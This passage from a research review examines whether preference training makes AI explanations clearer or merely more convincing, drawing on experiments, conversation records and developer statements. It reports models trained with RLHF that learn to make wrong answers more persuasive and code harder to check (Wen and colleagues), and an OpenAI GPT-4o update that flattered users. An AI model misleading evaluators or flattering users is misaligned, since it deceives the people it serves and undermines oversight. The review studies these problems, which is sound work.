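The programs became harder to read. The trained model's incorrect programs had more complicated branching and fewer helper functions, which are small named pieces of code that each do one job. In one example, the starting model had put an important check in a separate function, where people could easily find the mistake. The trained model's program for the same exercise used nested loops and conditions that people couldn't follow, so they wrote tests instead, and the program passed them all. It passed only 26.8% of the exercise's own tests,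 compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program.

Training raised approval by making bad arguments smoother and by making bad code so tangled that people fell back on a weaker way of checking it. Measuring perceived clarity might have revealed the problem with the code, but the bad arguments would probably have scored higher for being smoother.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers and tested them on 160 of the questions. These models became more accurate, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the harm. In the reading task, though, the correct reward depended only on the choice of answer, so the arguments stayed unconvincing and people often said they were unsure. In the programming task, people's confidence became more accurate.

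### Did the set-up cause the result?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the reading experiment's code and found a serious weakness, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the program cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o judged that about 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage at all.

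The language model usually couldn't produce the right answer, and the reward model couldn't identify it, so the language model could learn almost nothing except how to sound persuasive. In the rerun, the trained model gave the same letter, either always A or always B, in about 98% of its answers.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with a reward based on Arena votes, but gave both models the full passage. They also switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, the model did little better than guessing. But its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the reasoning step must also have made a difference.

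This is strong evidence that the original result depends on unusual conditions. But Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with people, so it doesn't show that the repaired training is harmless to readers. A model that is right 72% of the time could still be more convincing than before when it is wrong. They also repeated only one of the three training runs.

The forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They point out that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that developers with less computing power than the largest companies may still have this problem. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long source. They now describe the experiment as a "model organism", a system that researchers build to display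 a problem they want to study.

The point about raters is fair, since someone who rates an answer about an unfamiliar subject may be no better than that reward model at judging whether it is right. But the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and didn't mention either restriction, and a judge with no access to the source is an extreme case. The reading results are best taken as showing what can happen when the reward doesn't depend on the truth. The size of the effect is weak evidence of how large it would be in commercial assistants.

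The programming result has held up better. Training cut off roughly a third of the exercise descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged dense code, much as the penalty for each token led the small model trained by Clark, Martin and Mahowald to drop "that". But the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if these restrictions explained most of the effect on programmers. A bigger obstacle to applying the result to RLHF is that the reward came from two simple tests instead of ratings. The result may be more relevant to training on verifiable rewards, where an automatic check that is too easy could have the same effect.

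The models were also small, even for 2024. A larger model would give fewer wrong answers, but it might argue for them more convincingly. The experiment can't show which effect would matter more.

Judges had the same time limits for both models, so the limits alone can't explain why they did worse with the model trained by RLHF, though they probably made the difference larger. The time people spent also had a correlation of only about 0.1 with their accuracy in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), where they checked factual claims with different kinds of help. People may have spent longer on claims they found hard, so this is weak evidence about what a longer limit would do.

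### Longer explanations and confidence

Experiments that don't change how a model is trained avoid these problems, because researchers can vary one feature of the text and show the versions to different people. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, did this with length. They showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Some of the questions were multiple-choice, on school, university and professional subjects, and others were trivia.

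The researchers used a statistic called the AUC to measure whether people felt more confident about right answers than wrong ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and a value of 1 means that every right answer received more confidence than every wrong one.

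With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models had fairly good information about which answers were doubtful, but readers didn't get it from the explanations.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the explanations sounded and how long they were. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest explanations gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

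People were more confident in an answer when it came with a short explanation than when it came with none, and more confident still when the explanation was long. But the explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC, a measure of this ability on which 0.5 is chance, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. According to the researchers' statistical test, these results were about four times as likely if length had no effect on this ability as if it had one.

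This probably happened because most participants didn't know enough to use the extra detail. In the multiple-choice part, they also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When the answers differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39% of the time. An explanation of why two colliding carts end up with the same velocity helps someone check the answer only if they already know some physics. Other readers mainly take a longer explanation as a sign that the model knows the subject. Lambert suggests something similar about raters who judge quickly.

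Changing the wording helped more. To see what would happen if explanations matched the model's internal probability, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses that happened to say "I am not sure" when that probability was low and "I am sure" when it was high. People's confidence became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions didn't improve, however, since knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell a reader what the right one is.

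Shortening an explanation also removes some of its content, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of length. No one tested whether people understood the explanations, so the results are about trust rather than comprehension.

### Catching a faulty conclusion

Length may matter more when readers can find the mistake in the text itself. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals 15 problems adapted from the Watson–Glaser test, a critical-thinking test used by employers. For each problem, participants read ChatGPT's step-by-step reasoning and yes-or-no conclusion and judged whether the response was correct.

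One problem is whether the statement that freedom of speech is an important right in modern society assumes that free speech hasn't always been important in a democracy. The model's reasoning is that the statement is only about the present, and it correctly concludes that the assumption isn't necessary. In seven of the 15 problems, the researchers planted an error by changing the conclusion but not the reasoning. A careful reader could catch it without special knowledge, because the conclusion contradicted the reasoning.

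The responses ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into thirds by length.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rejecting a wrong response | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| 95% confidence interval | 13% to 42% | 36% to 71% | 17% to 49% |
| Chance of accepting a correct response | 72% | 81% | 80% |

A plausible explanation for the advantage of medium length is that a very short response gives the reader little reasoning to compare with the conclusion, while a long one makes it easier to lose track of the argument. This would fit the idea that too much compression and padding both make a text harder to use.

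But the evidence for a best length is weak. With only seven wrong responses, each third contained two or three on average, so one obvious contradiction could have produced much of the difference. The confidence intervals also overlap, and they may be too narrow, since the statistical model as described allows for differences between questions but not between people. Friedman and colleagues didn't set the lengths, and they recommend a larger study that compares responses of fixed lengths containing the same information.

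The low rate of rejection is more striking than the effect of length. Even at medium length, people accepted almost half of the conclusions that contradicted the reasoning above them. Some noticed the contradiction, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Others seem to have trusted the conclusion without checking it against the reasoning.

### Plain-language summaries

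None of these experiments compared how clear a text seemed with how much people learned from it. Research on plain-language summaries makes this comparison more directly. These summaries are short accounts of scientific studies for non-specialists, and many journals now ask for them.

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, took 50 scientific abstracts that already had a human-written summary. They had a language model write six more summaries of each abstract, using instructions that emphasised simplicity, informativeness, coherence, faithfulness to the source, all four or none of them. They recruited 150 people in the United States without medical training or advanced biology courses to rate the summaries on several qualities, including simplicity and coherence. The readers then answered multiple-choice questions, which were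 the same for every version, and wrote down what they remembered.

The model's summaries and the human ones were rated almost the same, except that the model's summaries meant to be informative got significantly lower marks for useful background. But readers answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human summaries. There was no significant difference in how much they remembered.

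The model's summaries taught readers less than the human ones did, but they scored as easier to read on all three formulas the researchers tried, including Flesch–Kincaid. They were also longer. The ratings differed little between the two, so neither the formulas nor the ratings would have given a developer much reason to prefer the human summaries.

Readers gave the lowest simplicity ratings to the summaries that the model wrote when asked for simplicity, so they may not find such writing simple.

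When Guo and colleagues analysed 459 responses that had passed stricter quality checks, readers who rated a summary higher also tended to do better on its questions. A rating one standard deviation higher went with a test score only about 0.04 to 0.05 higher on the study's normalised scale. Faithfulness and background predicted the scores slightly better than simplicity did. Because the link between ratings and scores is so weak, ratings can easily miss a difference in how well readers understand two smooth summaries.

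A summary that leaves out a fact will do badly on a question about that fact, however clearly it explains the rest, so some of the human writers' advantage on this test may come from what they chose to include. The comparison between writers also used all 1,346 complete responses, many from people who had rushed, taken very long or failed an attention check. Careless answers usually hide a difference more than they create one, but the comparison would be worth repeating with more attentive readers.

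A much larger study gives a more favourable picture of AI-written text. For *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), researchers at Google randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either original texts or a model's simplified versions. The 31 texts covered medicine, biology, law, finance, literature, philosophy, aerospace and computing. The model refined its own drafts, with the aim of losing as little information as possible. The study tested comprehension with multiple-choice questions and also asked people how easy they found the task. Those who read the simplified versions found it easier, by 0.33 points on a five-point scale. The researchers conclude that models can make complex information easier to understand.

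The two results are compatible because Google compared simplified texts with difficult originals, while Guo and colleagues compared a model's summaries with ones that people had already written for the public. A model can make a legal document or a research paper much clearer and still explain it less well than a person who set out to explain it.

Simplifying a text also helps some readers more than others. In one experiment in *Know Your Audience* (2024), people rated expert-written summaries at three levels of complexity. Those who knew least about the topic rated the simplest version 1.49 higher for reading ease than the most complex one. In the two groups who knew more, the differences were 0.78 and 0.70. The least knowledgeable group also found the simplest version easier to read than the middle one, but the other two groups' ratings of those two versions did not differ significantly.

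This supports the concern that expert raters may give similar ratings to a simple explanation and a moderately difficult one, even when a newcomer would find the simple one much easier.

Summaries that are easy to read can also be wrong. In a later experiment in *Know Your Audience*, GPT-3 wrote the summaries, and 4.2% of them reversed the finding. According to one, playing more video games can lead to more aggressive behaviour, when the study had found that it didn't. The false sentence is as easy to read as a true one, so ratings of reading ease don't reveal the error.

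### Medical advice in conversation

In these experiments, readers received a finished text. People using a chatbot also have to ask for what they need, and things can go wrong before the model answers. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom and ten medical scenarios. Participants had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do.

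Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use other sources. The people with a chatbot didn't do much better than the others, even though language models get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. The researchers concluded that people are better off with an online search or their own judgement.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations. According to a summary from Nature Asia (2026), people often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and the model sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information in return. Simulated conversations and existing benchmarks had not predicted these problems.

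So medical knowledge that a model shows in an exam may never reach the person who needs it. An exam question lists the relevant symptoms in medical terms and requires one answer. A worried person may leave out the key symptom because they don't know it matters. The shop manager might similarly ask why the site is slow without mentioning that somebody changed all the prices that morning.

Unclear writing is only part of the problem. Rewording the model's replies wouldn't have supplied the missing symptoms, although a clear question might have. Training on single answers does little to teach a model to ask such questions, because a rater who compares two replies to a fixed prompt can't see what the user would have said next. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

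### What each experiment varied

Only one of these experiments changed how a model was trained. The rest changed the text, the reader or the kind of help, so they can show which kinds of writing people understand but not whether training on ratings leads a model to write that way. The table sorts the experiments by what the researchers varied and which step in the argument for ratings each one tests.

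| Experiment | What varied | What people did | Step it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | The training reward | Judged whether answers were right | Whether the reward captures what matters, and whether optimisation preserves the link |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Length and stated confidence | Estimated the chance that an answer was right | Whether impressions track what readers can judge |
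| Friedman and colleagues | Length | Looked for wrong responses | None directly, as nobody rated clarity |
| Guo and colleagues | The writer and the instructions | Rated summaries and answered questions | Whether perceived clarity tracks comprehension |
| *LLM-based Text Simplification* | Original or simplified text | Answered questions and rated ease | Whether perceived clarity tracks comprehension |
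| *Know Your Audience* | Complexity, for readers with different knowledge | Rated ease | Whether the rater reads as the reader would |
| Bean and colleagues | The source of help | Identified conditions and chose what to do | None directly |

The experiment by Wen and colleagues can't separate the two steps in its row. In the reading task, the reward models had no access to the passage, so the reward already failed to capture correctness before optimisation began. The human test of OpenAI's prover and verifier also compared different training rewards, but those rewards came from an answer key and a small model, not from raters.

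None of these studies compared what readers learned from a model's explanations of the same material before and after ordinary preference training. Such an experiment wouldn't have to be expensive. Guo and colleagues paid readers a dollar for each summary. With their 50 abstracts and five readers per summary, comparing two versions of a model would take 500 readings and cost about $500 in payments to readers. Each version would get 250 readings, close to the 290 needed in the earlier example to detect a gap of ten percentage points. Lambert's examples of padding came from a Tülu 3 model before and after preference training, so suitable models already exist.

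## Assistants in use: conversation records, user feedback and developers' statements

Unlike participants in most of these experiments, people who use assistants in everyday life ask about their own affairs and can ask again when an answer doesn't help. Records of their conversations show where readers get stuck, although nobody tests what those readers understood.

### Signs that an answer didn't work

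*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) examines about 84,000 conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini from July to October 2025, roughly half about finance and half about health. The conversations came from people in the United States who had agreed to share their chat histories for payment.

The researchers looked for two things people do when an answer hasn't worked. The first is to repeat a request. A program removed common words from each message, then compared it with the user's earlier messages in the same conversation:

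similarity = max(S, shared / all, 0.85 × shared / shorter)

Here S measures how closely the two strings of characters match, "shared" is the number of distinct words that appear in both messages, "all" is the number that appear in either, and "shorter" is the number in the message with fewer. A message counts as a repeat if its similarity to any earlier one is at least 0.72.

Suppose a user asks "What is the best savings account?" and then "What is the best savings account for a child?" Every word left in the first message is also in the second, so the similarity is at least 0.85 and the second message counts as a repeat. But this user may have understood the first answer and now want a more specific one.

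The second sign is a complaint that the answer was confusing, such as "I don't get your answer". The researchers trained a small language model to find these messages and separate them from questions about the subject itself, such as what a term means, which their analysis leaves out. That is a serious gap, because people often have to ask what a term means when an assistant uses it without explaining it. If the shop manager replied "What is a retry guard?", the question probably wouldn't count.

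Wang and colleagues then measured five features of the assistant's answers:

- length in words
- reading ease, a Flesch score that is higher for easier text
- formatting, meaning headings, lists, bold passages and certain emojis per 30 words
- variety of vocabulary, or roughly how many words a text runs before fewer than 72% of them are different
- information density, the number of nouns, verbs and adjectives divided by the number of other words

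If a user repeated a request or complained, the researchers measured only the text before that point, so the repetition or complaint couldn't have influenced the answers they measured.

Their information density doesn't measure meaning per word. "Caching is a common technique that can improve performance", from the padded answer about the shop, scores about 2. "It should stop after three tries", from the clear answer, scores about 0.5, although the manager learns much more from it. The compressed note can't be scored because it has no other words to divide by.

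### No feature predicts difficulty alone

Wang and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of a repeat or complaint are twice as high, after adjusting for the other features, the topic, and the user's task and wording.

Longer answers were associated with fewer repeated requests. In both subjects, the odds ratio was 0.997 for each extra word, so the odds of a repeated request were about a quarter lower for an answer 100 words longer (0.997^100 ≈ 0.74). More varied vocabulary was also associated with fewer repeated requests, but reading ease and information density had no clear link with them.

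Each additional heading, list item or similar element per 30 words was associated with 10% higher odds of a repeated request in finance and 12% higher odds in health. But in health, it was associated with 22% lower odds of a complaint about confusion. Perhaps headings help people follow an answer even when it isn't the one they wanted.

Surprisingly, users complained slightly more about text that the reading-ease formula scored as easier. In both subjects, each extra point was associated with about 1% higher odds of a complaint. This is another reason not to use such a formula as a reward.

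Some features mattered only in combination. Wang and colleagues found that users repeated their requests much less often when short answers had varied vocabulary. This difference shrank as answers got longer, and in finance it disappeared at about 600 words. They found this pattern in both subjects, which makes it their most reliable result about wording.

It isn't obvious why varied wording would help. A clear explanation often repeats its terms on purpose, as the clear answer about the shop does with "copy" and "price service". Calling the price service a "pricing component" in the next sentence would raise the variety score and confuse the manager. Varied wording in a short answer may just mean the answer covers more of what the user asked.

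In finance, longer answers were associated with fewer complaints about confusion when information density was low, and with more when it was high. This fits the idea that extra words help when they explain things but hurt when they add more to decode. But the researchers didn't find the same pattern in health, and they tested many combinations, so the finance result could be due to chance.

They propose that a reader has a "conversational complexity budget", meaning that the reader can cope with a long answer or a dense one but may struggle with an answer that is both. They describe the budget as a theoretical interpretation because they didn't measure anyone's capacity. If it is right, training a model to be brief or to use short sentences could help some readers and hurt others.

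### The user's task

The user's task was a stronger predictor than most features of the text. The table gives odds ratios for conversations that included a task compared with those that didn't.

| Task | Finance: repeated request | Finance: complaint about confusion | Health: repeated request | Health: complaint about confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
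| Learning about a subject | 1.80 | 2.57 | 0.99 | 1.31 |
| Comparing or optimising options | 1.36 | 1.81 | 1.44 | 0.90 |
| Analysing the user's own data | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.61 | 2.01 |
| Complex research | 2.13 | 1.28 | 1.71 | 1.22 |

The values of 0.99, 0.90 and 1.22 for health could be due to chance. If, for example, 5% of other finance conversations included a complaint about confusion, an odds ratio of 2.57 would mean that about 12% of finance conversations in which people were trying to learn included one.

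Comprehension matters most when people are trying to learn, and in finance, learning was associated with the most complaints. Someone learning how a mortgage works has to connect several unfamiliar ideas, whereas looking up an interest rate only requires finding the number. People who want to learn may also be more willing to admit that they are confused.

Some of these differences may come from conversation length, since users who send more messages have more chances to repeat a request. Research and analysis probably take more messages than looking up a fact, but the statistical model doesn't adjust for how many messages a user sent. The program that identified tasks also made a fair number of mistakes, scoring about 0.7 on a standard measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

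Gemini conversations had about four times the odds of a repeated request and between 2.5 and 3 times the odds of a complaint. This isn't a fair test of the two assistants, because only about 3,000 of the conversations were with Gemini and people chose which assistant to use. The gap remained after adjusting for all five features of the text, so any part of it that comes from how the two assistants write must be due to something the researchers didn't measure, such as whether an explanation puts its points in a sensible order.

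### Readers who don't notice

Nobody assigned these answers at random, so the associations can't show what would happen if a developer changed the wording. For example, a hard question can lead to both a dense answer and a confused user, even if the density didn't cause the confusion.

The records also miss people who misunderstand without noticing and people who give up. Suppose that 100 people read a tangled answer and 30 misunderstand it, of whom 20 realise and ask again. Another 100 read a smooth answer and 40 misunderstand it, but only 5 realise and ask again. The tangled answer looks worse because it prompts four times as many follow-up questions, although fewer people misunderstood it. Unnoticed misunderstandings may well be common, since people accepted about half or more of the self-contradicting responses in the experiment by Friedman and colleagues.

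So these signs mostly measure perceived clarity. Their advantage is that they come from the reader instead of a paid rater. Wang and colleagues suggest that an assistant could react to them, for example by asking which part was unclear. That seems safer than using them as a reward, because a model that loses reward whenever users ask again could learn either to explain better or to sound so final that they don't ask.

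### Thumbs up and thumbs down

OpenAI has also trained its models on a simpler form of user feedback, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made its model more sycophantic. The company trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

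A small change in weights can do this. Suppose that a candid answer beats a flattering one by 1 point on the main signal and loses by 3 points on user feedback. If feedback has weight w and the main signal has the rest, the candid answer's lead is

(1 − w) × 1 − w × 3 = 1 − 4w

The candid answer scores 0.2 higher than the other answer when w is 0.2, and 0.2 lower when w is 0.3. If β is 0.1 and the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, the optimal policy gives the candid one about 88% of the time in the first case and about 12% in the second. These numbers are invented because OpenAI didn't publish its weights.

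OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. OpenAI had no test for flattery at that stage, even though the Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behaviour, explicitly discourages flattery.

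OpenAI's account is about flattery and doesn't discuss whether answers were clear. It notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but thumbs-down ratings, like complaints, miss smooth explanations that teach the reader nothing. A model that wrote such explanations could pass the same user tests as the flattering model did.

The timing of feedback also matters. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Like the hindsight ratings in *RLHS*, this should help when a bad explanation has consequences the user notices, but it helps less when users never find out that they misunderstood.

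OpenAI also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when tests with users look good, naming hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as examples. Unclear writing could also block a release, but OpenAI would need a test for it. The company already compares models by giving them to different groups of users. If some of those users answered one question about an explanation they had just read, the comparison would measure comprehension as well as approval.

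### Writing as a lower priority

At a town hall for developers on 26 January 2026, somebody asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, he replied, "I think we just screwed that up."

Altman said that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that because its capacity is limited, it sometimes neglects one thing to focus on another. He thought the choice was reasonable, but promised better writing in later versions and said that even models meant for coding should write well.

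His explanation doesn't settle whether ratings help or hurt clarity, because he described what the company had worked on but not which reward or training data had changed the prose. Clark, Martin and Mahowald suspect that training on verifiable rewards produces hard-to-read constructions. The explanation fits that suspicion, since developers use such rewards most in coding and reasoning, but it fits equally well with OpenAI having spent less time collecting good examples of writing. His remark does show that a leading developer can release a model whose prose many users find harder to read than an older model's, and that ordinary preference training doesn't always prevent this.

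Users later complained about other assistants. The AI Downside's *‘It Answers in Poetry Now’* (2026) collected posts from Reddit in August 2026 about Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. One user of Claude Opus 5 described having to ask repeatedly for a summary in simpler language. Another had to look up words and phrases that the newest Claude models used when discussing different professions. The website is devoted to the downsides of AI and chose these posts itself, so they can't show how common the problem was.

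Complaints like these are more useful to a developer than a thumbs-down because they explain what went wrong, but developers can still misread them. Several users called Opus 5 verbose, which a developer could take as a request for shorter answers. But somebody who can't follow a dense paragraph may also call it too long, even though they need a longer explanation in plainer words.

### From Opus 5 to Opus 5.5

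When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, it linked the model's clearer writing to feedback that earlier answers were sometimes hard to follow, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance*. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's claims that the model also puts key information earlier and follows instructions about writing more closely.

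Four days after the release, Arena posted a comparison of answers that the two models had given on its site. IT之家's *AI 写作特征减少* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures.

| | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 12.14 | 10.03 |
| Em dashes per 1,000 words | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| Semicolons per 1,000 words | 6.10 | 1.64 |
| Words per answer | 453 | 481 |

Ten of Arena's twelve measures moved in the direction Arena considers better. *Claude Opus 5.5 écrit moins “comme une IA”*, from menow.fr, reports that long words also became slightly less common, while cautious words such as "perhaps" and "probably" became much more common. More caution could help readers if it appears where the model is unsure, but word counts can't show whether it does.

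Opus 5.5's shorter sentences could be almost entirely due to punctuation. Opus 5 wrote about 82 sentences per 1,000 words and Opus 5.5 about 100, but Opus 5.5 also used about 19 fewer dashes and semicolons per 1,000 words. Replacing most of those marks with full stops would shorten sentences by this much and lower the Flesch–Kincaid grade by about 0.8, without any change in grammar or vocabulary.

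A model can also swap one punctuation mark for another. The blog post *Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments* reports that, in a programmer's own records, Opus 5 had replaced em dashes with double hyphens in code comments. Counting em dashes would show a change in style, although nothing had changed for the reader.

There is better evidence that Opus 5.5 changed in other ways, since Clark, Martin and Mahowald found fewer hard constructions in its writing on most of their measures. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) describes another comparison, by the marketing agency Graphite. Graphite had ten models write articles on 9,974 topics, using the same prompt for every model, and compared the results with human articles published before ChatGPT.

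Graphite measured how far each model's choice of words was from the human articles with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the frequencies of words in the two collections and M is their average, then

divergence = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is 0 if both collections use every word equally often. It fell from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5. For OpenAI's models it rose, from 0.101 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.109 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Clubic's *Les textes de Claude Opus 5.5 sont plus humains*.

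Graphite also had Claude Opus 5 score the articles from 0 to 100 for "mannered prose", which Anthropic defines as metaphors and flourishes in place of a direct statement. This measure is closer to clarity than a count of dashes, because readers have to work out what a metaphor stands for. Opus 5.5 scored 10.57, Opus 5 scored 16.75 and the human articles scored 6.65. Claude Opus 5 wasn't told who had written each article. It rated its own prose as more mannered than Opus 5.5's, so a preference for its own style can't explain the improvement.

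GPT-6 Astra did better than Opus 5.5 on this measure, at about 1.2 times the human score, even though its choice of words was further from human writing. A model can evidently be direct while using unusual words. Neither score measures how much a reader would understand.

Opus 5.5 has its own verbal habits. It wrote "this matters", a way to call something important without giving a reason, 116 times as often as people did. Graphite found 2,548 words, phrases and patterns that Opus 5.5 used at least twice as often as people, only 4% fewer than for Opus 5. *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) describes the same turnover in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where users notice a phrase, complain about it and see it disappear with the next model. In July 2025, a user typed "Yes please" to agree to deleting some code, and Claude Code replied, "You're absolutely right!"

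Anthropic's reported claims describe the improvements in the writing but not the training that produced them. The company could have given raters new instructions, added better examples, or rewarded the model for avoiding mannered prose. cmart (2026), in *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, wondered whether millions of choices by raters had produced Claude's earlier style, but doubted it because centuries of readers' choices hadn't pushed human writing the same way. This objection is weak because human authors don't optimise against a learned score, which can turn a slight preference into a near certainty. But it is no easier to show that ratings were responsible than to rule them out.

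The change bears on the theory that pressure to save tokens makes prose dense. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 can complete many tasks with fewer tokens than Opus 5, yet its answers on Arena were about 6% longer and used simpler sentences. If both results hold up, the savings probably came from the model's reasoning and tool use. A developer could then cut the cost of a task without compressing the explanation that the user reads.
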